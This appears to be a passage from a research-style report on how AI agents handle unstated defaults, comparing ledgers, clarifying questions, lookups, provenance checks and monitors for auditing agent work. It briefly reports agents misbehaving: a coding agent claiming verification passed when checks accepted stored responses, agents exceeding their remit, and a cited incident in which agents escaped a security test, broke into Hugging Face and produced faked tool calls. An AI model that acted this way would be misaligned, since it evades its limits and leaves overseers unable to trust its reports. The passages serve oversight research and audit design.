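Each person should stay in one group, because someone who has read an entry about currency will probably look for currency errors in later tasks. The fourth group is there because any extra text might make people slow down and check.

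The trial would measure all four outcomes separately. After each task, participants would rate how much in control they felt. Then, with the screen hidden, they would say which currency, unit or time zone the agent had used and who had chosen it. An error would count as detected only if they named both the wrong value and the right one. To measure timely correction, the researchers would give every task a deadline on a simulated clock and check whether the corrected payment or order was right. They should also record confidence, time spent and how many correct tasks people stopped by mistake, since a ledger could also lead people to cancel correct payments.

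The trial would have to be much larger than most existing studies. Suppose people correct 40% of the wrong defaults in time without a ledger, and 60% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 97 people in each group, or nearly 400 across all groups, if each person reviewed one error. Having each person review three errors would reduce the number of people needed, but not to a third, because the same person tends to do well or badly on all of them.

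Half of the tasks in this design contain an error, which is far more than a buyer would normally see and may keep people unusually alert. A longer version with rare errors would better reflect everyday use, when attention fades.

Comparing the complete ledger with the plain summary would show whether stating the assumptions helps people correct errors. Comparing the incomplete ledger with the usual closing message would measure false assurance. If people with the incomplete ledger corrected fewer errors than people with no ledger, developers would need to know how much an agent's ledger leaves out before showing it to a buyer.

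## What recording costs in autonomy and reading

Even a ledger that helps the buyer catch errors takes time to read, and the buyer spends most of that time on defaults that were right. A clarifying question takes more time and stops the agent until somebody answers. A silent default takes no time and does no harm unless it is wrong. A developer choosing between them has to weigh small, frequent delays against the rarer but greater harm of a wrong default that nobody was told about.

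### Pricing a gap

A simple model can do this for a single gap. It is illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured these quantities for a working agent:

- *p* is the chance that the default is wrong.
- *C* is the loss if nobody catches it.
- *q* is the cost of a question, including the wait for an answer.
- *r* is the cost of reading an entry.
- *d* is the chance that the overseer catches a wrong default by reading its entry.
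- *k* is the cost of correcting a default that the overseer has caught.

If the agent stays silent, the average cost is *pC*. If it asks, the cost is *q*, assuming the buyer answers correctly. If it records the default, the average cost is:

*r* + *p*[*dk* + (1 − *d*)*C*]

The buyer always spends *r* to read the entry. When the default is wrong, the buyer either catches it and spends *k*, or misses it and loses *C*.

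Suppose a default is wrong 5% of the time, asking a question costs £5 and reading an entry costs 50p. The buyer catches 60% of the wrong defaults, and each correction costs £20.

| Loss if missed | Silence | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £1.50 | £5.00 | £1.70 |
| £60 | £3.00 | £5.00 | £2.30 |
| £400 | £20.00 | £5.00 | £9.10 |

With these numbers, the agent's cheapest option is to say nothing if the loss is below about £37, record the default if the loss is between that and £195, and ask a question if the loss is higher.

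Recording a default costs the buyer less on average than not recording it only if *pd*(*C* − *k*) is greater than *r*, where *C* − *k* is what the buyer saves by correcting the error. If nobody can undo the action, *k* equals *C* and reading the entry afterwards saves nothing. For a £400 loss, not recording the default then costs £20 on average and recording it costs £20.50, because reading the entry costs the buyer another 50p. The entry might still stop next month's agent from treating the guess as a fact.

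For the Toronto payment, *k* is small until the buyer's chance to cancel ends on Friday, and larger once the money has gone.

The chance of error matters as much as the size of the loss. If the agent guesses the currency wrong 40% of the time and each wrong guess loses £60, silence costs £24 on average, an entry costs £14.90 and a question still costs £5. For a £60 loss, a question is the cheapest response when the chance of error is above 12.5%.

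The model slightly overstates the value of entries because it assumes that nobody would catch a wrong default without one. It also overstates the value of questions because it assumes that the agent notices the gap and that the answer settles the matter.

### What the answers are worth

Researchers usually test clarifying questions by removing information from a complete task. Another model plays the user and answers questions from the complete version.

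*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 software bug reports until an agent should no longer be able to fix the bug from the report alone. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used incomplete versions of reports from the same collection, and assigned one agent to spot gaps and another to fix the code. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted goals, constraints, inputs or background from office, software and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones.

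| Study | Effect of questions on success | Evidence on needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Up to 74% higher than without questions | When strongly encouraged to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 3% of complete reports and Llama 3.1 70B on 93% |
| Edwards and Schuster | 54.8% without questions, 69.4% with them (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Asked on 68.8% of tasks, all of them incomplete |
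| Pu and colleagues | 47% without, 78% with (Claude Opus 4.5, tool-use tasks) | A judge model found too many questions in 8% to 38% of the runs that had any |
| Fang and colleagues | 62.5% when the agent chose its own questions, 64.6% with their method (GPT-5.5) | Their method asked on 5% of complete tasks, using a smaller model |

Some of the Edwards and Schuster figures come second-hand from Vaughan (2026), *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*. With complete reports, the agent solved 70.4% of the tasks, so asking questions recovered nearly everything it had lost to incomplete ones. On the tasks where it chose not to ask, it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, which suggests it mostly skipped questions it didn't need.

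Answers are clearly valuable when the missing information decides the outcome. But Pu and colleagues selected for such cases. They kept only tool-use tasks that three leading models could already do with complete instructions, and in half of the incomplete versions, agents always failed without the missing detail. On the software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 79% of the time whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% on the same tasks, and on the office tasks all five models gained between four and seven points. (Success here means at least one good result in three attempts.)

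Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect a different bias in the bug reports. Some models may have seen the bugs in training and filled the gaps from memory, which would make staying silent look more effective than it is.

Agents often don't ask when they need to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the complete or the shortened report and let it decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened reports. This fell to 18% when the instruction said that its success depended on having every detail. The same encouragement made DeepSeek-V2 ask less often, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions. These are old models, and newer ones may respond more sensibly, but a developer shouldn't assume that one sentence in a prompt will have the same effect on every model.

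Other agents ask too many questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on the tool-use tasks, and it gained less per question than any other model on those tasks. In the study of engineering briefs, 45 of Codex's 59 questions were about complete briefs. Each needless question adds the full *q*, and the buyer may also start answering without thinking.

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents would save their questions for important gaps when interrupting the user seemed more disruptive. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the agent with the busy executive asked 124 questions, and being able to ask raised its average score by 16.7 points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions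 therefore added about half as many points per question as the first 124.

The prompt about the executive also included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. It didn't include an instruction to record them, although a ledger is most useful to a user who can't take questions.

Vague wording can also make a gap in an instruction harder to notice. Pu and colleagues found that when they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail may have made its absence easier to notice. The "1,500" on the Toronto invoice is more like the vague phrase, because it looks like a complete amount.

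### Asking only if the answer matters

Fang and colleagues tried to remove needless questions by testing whether the answer would change anything. Their system, CONTRA, lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It drops irrelevant questions, and it drops questions the instruction already answers if it can cite the words that answer them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably give different results on at least one input. This applies Wu's definition of an assumption by running programs instead of relying on a model's opinion about what would differ.

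Averaged over four models, agents using the method asked 38% of the questions on the benchmark's list, compared with 19% when they decided for themselves. The share of their questions that were on the list also rose, from 42% to 45%. The other 55% count as needless by this measure, though it also counts a sensible question as needless if the list omits it.

The better questions barely improved the programs. GPT-5.5 went from asking 15% of the listed questions to 37%, but its share of working programs rose by only about two percentage points. The agents may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, the tests may not have covered those details, or the agents may have received the right answers and still written faulty code. If the agents guessed correctly, the chance of error was low and many of the questions weren't worth asking.

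Edwards and Schuster's method shows the same gap between finding questions and completing tasks. It recovered nearly all the success lost on the bug reports, but it asked only 24% of the listed questions when Fang and colleagues ran it on their own tasks. The tests for a bug fix may check only a few of the choices an agent makes.

### Looking the answer up first

Some questions are unnecessary because the answer is in a file the agent hasn't opened. In the experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

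*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to look things up before any action that changes something, such as placing an order. In its example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that goes straight to the checkout buys those too.

ACCORD pauses the agent at that point. A second agent receives the proposed action and everything the first one has seen so far, and checks whether they conflict. It can open emails, carts or documents but can't change them. Without asking the user anything, it then either approves the action or rejects it and sends the first agent back with the relevant evidence.

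This approach was tested on AppWorld, a simulation of one person's everyday apps. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6% with GPT-5-mini and from 73.4% to 84.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simple instruction to inspect content instead of guessing raised GPT-5-mini's rate to 54.2% by itself, which is much of that model's gain. Having the agent criticize its own actions without looking anything up, which gives it no new information, lowered the rate slightly.

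Opening more documents isn't always enough. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed AppWorld runs without ACCORD. Eleven failed mainly because the agent had never gathered the information it needed, but in another 10 the agent had seen the right information and ignored it.

These lookups take more computing and make the user wait longer, but they don't require the user's attention. Agents using ACCORD read from their environment about 1.65 times as often, and the second agent adds at least one more model call before each change.

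AppWorld also suits the method because the answers are usually somewhere in the apps. But only the supplier may know the currency of the Toronto invoice, or it may be on a document that nobody has uploaded. Under ACCORD's instructions for AppWorld, the second agent should approve an action if it still can't determine whether the action is correct. This lets the first agent continue, but it also lets through the guesses that most need a ledger entry. A developer could instead have the second agent record each unresolved value in the ledger or ask the buyer about it.

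If lookups settle eight gaps out of ten, the buyer has two entries to read instead of ten. Those two will probably be harder than average, so the agent's guesses about them are more likely to be wrong. A lookup can also return an old guess, such as the "USD" that a previous agent stored for the supplier. The ledger would then have no entry for that guess, even if it was wrong.

### The price of more entries

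In the model, reading ten entries takes as long as answering one question. Reading a ledger that records everything can therefore use up the time the ledger was supposed to save.

Fang and colleagues also built a plug-in for Claude Code that reports an agent's decisions after each change to a program, which is close to a ledger for code. The plug-in reported 262 decisions over 40 single-function tasks, or 6.6 per task, compared with 3.8 per task in AssumptionMiner's reference list. The descriptions of half the tasks already determined what the program should do, so many of these decisions probably concerned other matters, such as documentation and tests.

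In a demonstration, the request was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library for web requests. The plug-in reported five decisions:

- The agent added a name that other programmers could start to rely on.
- It changed the documentation without being asked.
- It wrote no test for the new behavior.
- It left the library compatible with an older component that doesn't support Brotli.
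- It announced support for every format the component could handle, instead of adding Brotli alone.

The last two could cause trouble for users later, while the first three look routine. All five are accurate, but a developer has to read the whole list to find the serious ones.

The report also took longer to produce than the code. The agent wrote the code in 40 seconds for $0.47, and the plug-in wrote the report in 90 seconds for $0.17. A further test of one decision ran in the background for 15 seconds and cost $0.06. Reporting and testing raised the bill by about half, and the developer waited more than three times as long for the complete result. These figures come from a single run. Computing will probably get cheaper, but developers won't have more attention to give to the reports.

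Suppose an overseer checks 20 such tasks a day. At 6.6 entries per task and 10 seconds per entry, reading the entries takes about 22 minutes. If 5% of the defaults are wrong, 19 of every 20 entries record a default that was fine, so the overseer gradually learns to skip them.

Skipping entries when reading the record lowers *d*, the chance of catching a wrong default. For a £60 loss, if *d* falls from 60% to 20%, the average cost of recording rises from £2.30 to £3.10. Once *d* falls below 25%, recording costs the buyer more than silence, even if every entry is true.

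### Approving without reading

The best evidence about this habit comes from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks to run a command or change a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

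Showing people more of the agent's work doesn't ensure that they look at it. Some interviewees chose not to use the reasoning the agent displayed. In the survey, 67% said they checked the agent's reasoning or logs, but people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share may be lower.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests may be reasonable. To tell whether users are inattentive, researchers need to know which requests they should have refused. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that comes closer to testing this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and when an agent went beyond its remit, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

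A permission prompt blocks the agent, so people have a reason to dismiss it quickly. A ledger entry avoids that pressure by letting the agent continue, but it is even easier to ignore.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the problem gets worse with time. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them. The reviewer takes shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations, and gradually loses the practice needed to judge the work. Developers may then train the next agent on the reviewer's approvals. A tired reviewer approves whatever is easy to skim, so the agent learns to write smooth, confident summaries. A ledger could get worse in the same way if developers treated every approved entry as a good one.

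The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and replies that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorize an agent's actions while following a plan with many steps. It also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong one too much. This second argument applies directly to ledgers. The evidence for lost skills is weaker, since it comes partly from self-reports and from early research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The case for shorter ledgers doesn't depend on that evidence, because ordinary fatigue is enough to justify them.

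### Shortening the ledger

A developer can leave out entries when the agent's uncertainty is below some threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent score how uncertain the request is. A score of 0 means that the request specifies everything, 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The agent has to ask if the score reaches a set level. For a ledger, a developer could set two levels, a low one for writing an entry and a higher one for asking a question.

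This kind of threshold hides confident mistakes. If "Canadian dollars" seems obvious to the agent, the currency gets a low score and the agent doesn't show it to the buyer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes training agents with a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, which might improve the scores. But the calculation also has to include how much each default matters, because the payment reference may be as uncertain as the currency and matter far less.

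The threshold should therefore also reflect the possible loss, which agents may judge poorly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* varied cues about how far the damage from a mistake could spread in 69 kinds of software-operations task, and found that they had only a weak effect on what the agents did. For payments, ordinary software could calculate the difference between the possible amounts and check whether the bank allows cancellation. Even then, a threshold applied to each payment can miss small errors that recur. A £10 mistake is well below the £37 at which recording starts to pay in the model, but repeated on 200 payments a month it costs £2,000 a month.

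Ranking keeps every entry and puts the most consequential first. The plug-in by Fang and colleagues does this with fixed rules that consider factors such as how much a decision affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Ranking also suits how people already read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But readers may stop after the first few entries, so ranking a default too low can hide it almost as well as leaving it out. For example, an entry about who pays the transfer fees looks trivial, but a wrong guess can leave the invoice underpaid.

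An agent can group similar entries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the related changes together. The buyer might read "Assumed Canadian dollars for 12 suppliers in Canada" instead of 12 separate entries. But if one of the 12 always bills in US dollars, the buyer may miss the mistake because the grouped entry looks right. Listing the suppliers and amounts under the heading would help, but it would use up some of the space saved.

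Grouping can also delay the entries until the buyer can no longer cancel. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it all at once at the end.

Standing preferences reduce the number of defaults an agent has to assume. If the buyer tells the agent to pay this supplier in US dollars from now on, the agent no longer has to assume a currency. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests whether coding assistants can learn a user's preferences in earlier sessions and ask fewer questions later. A reader commenting on the paper pointed out the risk that the assistant will keep applying last month's preferences to this week's problems.

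An agent should be especially careful about inferring preferences from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may have clicked through out of fatigue. If the buyer approved "Canadian dollars" five times without reading it, the agent has learned nothing about the supplier.

Rules that people write themselves also have limits. In Yan's experiment, such rules blocked fewer of the agent's excesses than approving each action did. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, perhaps because they couldn't foresee which cases would come up. A rule about one supplier's currency is narrower and easier to get right, but the supplier may change banks or start billing in another currency. The buyer could give the rule an end date, and the agent could summarize its use in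 one line of the ledger, such as "Used your US-dollar rule for three payments this month".

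## How a ledger can be audited

The shorter a ledger gets, the more the buyer depends on whatever decided which entries to leave out. Somebody therefore has to check the ledger itself, whether that is the buyer, an accountant or a program. There are three separate things to find out:

- Truth: does each entry match what the agent did?
- Completeness: does the ledger list every material default?
- Integrity: has anyone altered the record since the agent wrote it?

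A ledger can pass two of these checks and fail the third. For example, a ledger that nobody has altered and whose entries are all true may still leave out who pays the transfer fees.

### Why a tamper-evident log is not enough

Integrity is the easiest of the three to check, because the checker doesn't have to understand the payment. A common method is to store a hash with each entry, which is a short code that a program computes from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If somebody later changes "USD" to "CAD", the hashes stop matching from that entry onward. A digital signature also shows which program produced the record.

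If the agent pays in US dollars but writes "Canadian dollars" in the ledger, the software signs the false entry and the signature stays valid. If the agent never writes an entry about the transfer fees, all the other fingerprints still match. Kainan and Hershman (2026) designed a system at the software company JFrog for signing records of agents' work. In *Agentic process evidence*, they acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record.

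Longer logs don't solve the problem either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can settle a factual question about an event only if it labels the kind of event and links it to whatever the answer depends on. A log line such as "10:00, CAD 1,500 sent, permitted" can't show whether the buyer chose Canadian dollars, because it doesn't mark the currency as assumed or connect it to the instruction. In a ledger, the source tag is the label, and the user's words provide the link. Janssen claims only that both are necessary, since a record with both can still be false. The paper includes a plan to test the idea on three panels of experts but no results yet.

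### Checking an entry against the payment

The currency entry for the Toronto invoice records that the agent assumed 1,500 Canadian dollars because the supplier is in Toronto and the agent found no invoice or past payment. An auditor can check each part of the entry against something outside the ledger.

| Part of the entry | Where to look | Sign of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent's call to the payment tool | "USD" in the currency field |
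| Affected action | The bank's confirmation, the accounts and the supplier's record | The bank sent £1,500 |
| Source tag | The instruction and every document the agent opened | An opened email that gives the currency |
| Reason | The agent's searches | No search for an invoice |

A program can do most of this for every payment. It has to check the output as well as the tool call, because the tool may have its own default. If the agent sends "CAD" but the tool ignores that field and uses the account's currency, the ledger entry matches the call, but the supplier still gets £1,500.

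The reason is harder to check, because it can be true but misleading. An agent that searched only one empty folder can truthfully write "No invoice found". *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The researchers asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve some software and verify it, which included checking a live connection to an online service. All four checks passed, and Codex reported that the verification had passed, but the checks also accepted stored responses. When Codex repeated the task with a reviewing tool, it found that its response was stored and that it had made no live request.

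The auditor should also get the tool calls from the bank or from the software that runs the tools, not from the agent. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

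### Changing the currency and running the task again

The currency entry also predicts that the payment would have cost £1,167 instead of £833 if the agent had assumed US dollars. To test this, an auditor can set up a simulated bank and accounts as they were just before the agent filled in the currency, replace "CAD" with "USD" and let the agent continue. The amount, the cost in the accounts and the supplier's stored currency should all change, but the payment date should stay the same.

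One rerun isn't enough, because an agent may act differently the second time by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026) show how to allow for this in *ReplayRCA*. They collected 62 failed runs in a simulated back office and asked 13 models to repair each one by replacing a single action. To test each proposed repair, they restored the exact state before that action, made the replacement and had the original agent continue from there five times. As a control, they also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same state, and subtracted its success rate from the repair's.

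As a control, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the original action. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though all of these runs had failed before. Without this control, a repair that did nothing could have seemed to work more than a quarter of the time.

An audit of the currency entry could use the same design, with five reruns for each currency. These results are invented:

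| Result | Reruns with Canadian dollars | Reruns with US dollars | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent | £833 every time | £1,167 every time | The amount depends on the currency, as the entry implies |
| Cost in the accounts | £833 every time | £833 every time | The entry is wrong about the accounts |
| Payment date | 5 April three times, 4 May twice | 5 April three times, 4 May twice | The date varies, but not because of the currency |

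An auditor can test the stated reason similarly, by changing the supplier's city from Toronto to Chicago. If the agent still chooses Canadian dollars, the city probably didn't determine its choice.

These tests need a system that the auditor can restore exactly. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis repeated every recorded action and checked that every response was identical. A real bank doesn't allow that, so the auditor would need a good simulation. Each test also takes ten partial runs, so an auditor could reasonably test a sample of entries but not all of them.

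### Finding defaults that the ledger leaves out

Reruns with a changed assumption can only test defaults that somebody has already listed. To look for missing ones, an auditor can plant gaps, as in the training scheme described earlier, but should use gaps the agent has not trained on. If the agent lists 24 of 30 planted gaps, its recall is 80%, although with so few gaps the true figure could be between about 63% and 90%. The result also applies only to the kinds of gap the auditor thought of planting.

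Repeated runs can reveal gaps that nobody thought of. The auditor gives the agent the same instruction ten times in the simulated bank and compares every field. In the invented results above, the date changed between runs, so the instruction can't have settled it. A ledger with no entry for the date is therefore incomplete.

Repeated runs reveal a choice only if it varies. If the agent picks Canadian dollars 60% of the time, ten runs will almost certainly include another currency. If it picks them 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten runs agree, and at 99% that chance rises to 90%. No number of runs will reveal a choice that never varies, such as the dollar prices that one model always gave Miao and colleagues.

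An auditor can expose a default like that by changing the context. Wang and Suresh found that the language of a question affects which country's rules a model assumes, so the auditor could translate the invoice instruction into French. The auditor could also move the buyer from London to Chicago and leave the rest alone. If the payment date moves from 5 April to 4 May, the agent was relying on a default for the date order, even if every run for the London buyer gave 5 April.

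The change doesn't show that either date is wrong, since a buyer in Chicago probably puts the month first. If the currency stays the same in every version, the agent may be using a fixed default or may have found the currency in a document. The auditor has to trace the value to its source to find out which.

### Tracing each value to a source

Provenance analysis is the practice of tracing where a piece of data came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, apply it to agents. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, intercepts a tool call before it runs and uses a language model to check three things in turn:

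1. whether the tool suits the current step of the task
2. whether each value in the call comes from the user's request or from the results of earlier calls
3. whether the same information would also support a different action

A value can be supported without matching its source word for word. In one example, $1,700 counts as supported because the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. In the last step, the model doesn't see the agent's proposed action, so it can't simply rationalize it.

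The payment tool suits the invoice task, and the 1,500 comes from the buyer's instruction, but "CAD" doesn't appear there. If the model doesn't count "Toronto" as enough support for "CAD", the guard blocks the payment at the second step. If it does, the third step should still catch the guess, because the instruction also supports a payment in US dollars.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt to judge whether the action departed from what the user wanted. The table gives averages over 11 models.

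| Recorded runs | Outcome | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 with an unjustified action, mostly after an incomplete request | Missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| 62 office tasks with a wrong action | Missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 34 with only justified actions | Stopped needlessly | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful office tasks | Stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The cases in the first row are the closest to silent defaults, and the improvement there is very large. With ProvenanceGuard, each of the 11 models missed fewer than 5% of these cases. The choice of model mattered much more on the office tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash missed 0.3% of the wrong actions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 51%.

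The increase in needless stops, from 10.9% to 14.5%, is less certain. It was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. Some of the 326 successful tasks may also have had incomplete instructions, so stopping them may not always have been a mistake. The recordings also didn't include the agents' plans, which ProvenanceGuard needs, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them.

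ProvenanceGuard doesn't trace text the agent is supposed to compose, such as a message to the supplier. It also skips tools that only look things up. It cost about 1.1 cents per case on average across four commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt.

The guard was designed to block actions, but an auditor could also compare its findings with the ledger. If the guard finds no source for a value and the ledger has no entry for it, the ledger is missing a default. If the agent tagged the value "stated" but the guard can't find it in the instruction, the tag is false. Claude's tag on the steel in the engineering study would have failed this check.

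### Monitors that look for undisclosed decisions

A monitor can also read everything the agent did and pick out decisions the user should check. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test such monitors on software tasks. It has three parts with 100 examples each.

SpecGAP tests whether the monitor can find program behavior that a description leaves out. Sun and colleagues started with programs and detailed descriptions of what each program should do. They deleted 484 requirements, four or five from most descriptions, but left the programs unchanged. For example, a description might no longer include the rule for scoring unanswered questions, although the program still applies it.

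SilentSwap keeps the description complete and changes the program in five places. In one illustration, the program scores answers by similarity of meaning instead of requiring an exact match. The program's existing tests still pass. These changes are departures from instructions, not defaults, but they can go unnoticed in the same way.

FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents in which the programmer later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives the conversation up to the objection and has to identify the decision that caused it. In one example, an agent's cleanup risked deleting data the programmer wanted to keep.

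Language models drafted the reference answers, and people then checked them. For SpecGAP, models located the code for each deleted requirement in two independent ways, and a reviewer chose the better answer or, in a third of cases, rewrote it. For SilentSwap, an additional test had to pass on the original program and fail after the change. For FeedbackTrace, reviewers identified the decision, its effect and the one or two pieces of evidence that proved it. Two reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the answers in each part.

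Eight models served as monitors. Two other models judged whether the monitors' descriptions were right, and a program compared the locations and evidence the monitors cited with the reference answers. All scores run from 0 to 1. The score for finding missing requirements is an F1, with half credit for partial matches.

The monitors worked either from the original material or from a graph that organized it. An ordinary program builds the graph by grouping evidence that belongs to the same activity and linking related activities. For the Toronto payment, the graph would group the buyer's request, the agent's action and the bank's reply, even if they were many steps apart.

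| Task | Original material, weakest to best monitor | Graph, weakest to best monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: find the missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SpecGAP: ask a question that would settle them | 0.31–0.93 | 0.55–0.96 |
| SpecGAP: locate the code | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap: identify the changed code, according to the judges | 0.17–0.51 | 0.23–0.61 |
| SilentSwap: describe the changes | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
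| SilentSwap: match the exact lines | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace: describe the decision | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: choose evidence that proves it | 0.35–0.59 | 0.37–0.60 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Kimi K3 was the best at finding missing requirements, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the weakest. The scores for asking questions look high because they count only requirements the monitor had already found. Once a monitor finds a missing requirement, it can usually ask a sensible question about it.

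The graph raised 67 of the 72 scores, but usually not by much. The average score rose from 0.35 to 0.40 for finding missing requirements and from 0.42 to 0.47 for describing the decision in a real conversation. It rose more for matching the exact lines of changed code, from 0.41 to 0.56.

Even with the graph, Kimi K3 missed or only partly described 258 of the 484 deleted requirements (53%). In about three-quarters of those failures, it had the relevant code in view. Sun and colleagues analyzed the failures of three monitors in FeedbackTrace and found that the monitors had the necessary evidence in view every time. Showing a monitor more of the record would therefore fix only a minority of its errors.

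Long records made the task harder. When three monitors read the original material, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of conversations in the shortest third but only 42% of those in the longest third.

These scores probably understate what monitors can do, because all eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, and the strongest models of late 2026 were not tested. But FeedbackTrace is too easy in one respect, because it leaves out the worst silent defaults, which nobody notices, and contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

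### What an alert is worth

In the main test, the monitors were told that every conversation contained a decision worth reporting. A buyer's monitor wouldn't have that information, so Sun and colleagues also tested three of them on a mix of 50 conversations with such a decision and 50 without. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the conversations with such a decision and 16% of the others. Kimi K3 flagged 58% and 30%, and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%.

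To see what this would mean for an overseer, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tasks contain an important decision the agent didn't disclose.

| Monitor | Important decisions flagged | Other tasks flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 27 of 50 | 152 of 950 | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 29 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 50 | 798 of 950 | 6% |

An overseer using GLM-5.3 would check 179 tasks to find 27 problems and would miss the other 23. When GLM-5.3 raises no alert, the chance that a task has a problem falls only from 5% to about 3%. An overseer using Luna would miss three problems but would have to check 845 tasks. These figures overstate the monitors' accuracy, because an alert counted as correct even if the monitor had not identified the right decision.

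The monitors did better with planted gaps. On SpecGAP, they flagged 76% to 84% of the descriptions with missing requirements and 16% to 22% of the complete ones. For now, an overseer could use such a monitor to decide which tasks to check first, but the lack of a flag doesn't prove that a ledger is complete.

Monitors that do well in an audit after the event may do worse while the agent is working. Canale and Soulis had four models try to repair the same 62 failed runs, both after the event and live. In the live version, the models weren't told that the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs raised the success rate by 45 percentage points after the event but by only 31 points live. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two. A buyer who wants to stop a payment before Friday should therefore choose a monitor based on its live results.

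### Estimating what everyone missed

Two auditors can estimate how many defaults they both missed by comparing their lists. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and software engineers use it to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. Suppose two auditors separately read the record of a long task. One finds 12 material defaults, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, so together they have found 14. The method estimates the total as 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, which suggests that they both missed about one.

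The second auditor found 8 of the first auditor's 12, or two-thirds. If that auditor also found two-thirds of all the defaults, then the 10 on the second list are two-thirds of the total, which must be 15. The general formula is:

total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists = (12 × 10) ÷ 8 = 15

Together, the auditors have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different defaults, so by this estimate one is still missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common variant of the formula gives 14.9 with a standard error of about 1.2, so a total of 17 would not be surprising.

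The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every default is equally easy to find. In practice, some are much harder to find than others. Suppose the task has 20 defaults. Each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each of ten obvious ones, such as the currency, and a 20% chance of finding each of ten obscure ones, such as who pays the transfer fees. On average, each auditor finds 11, and 8.5 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 14, six too few.

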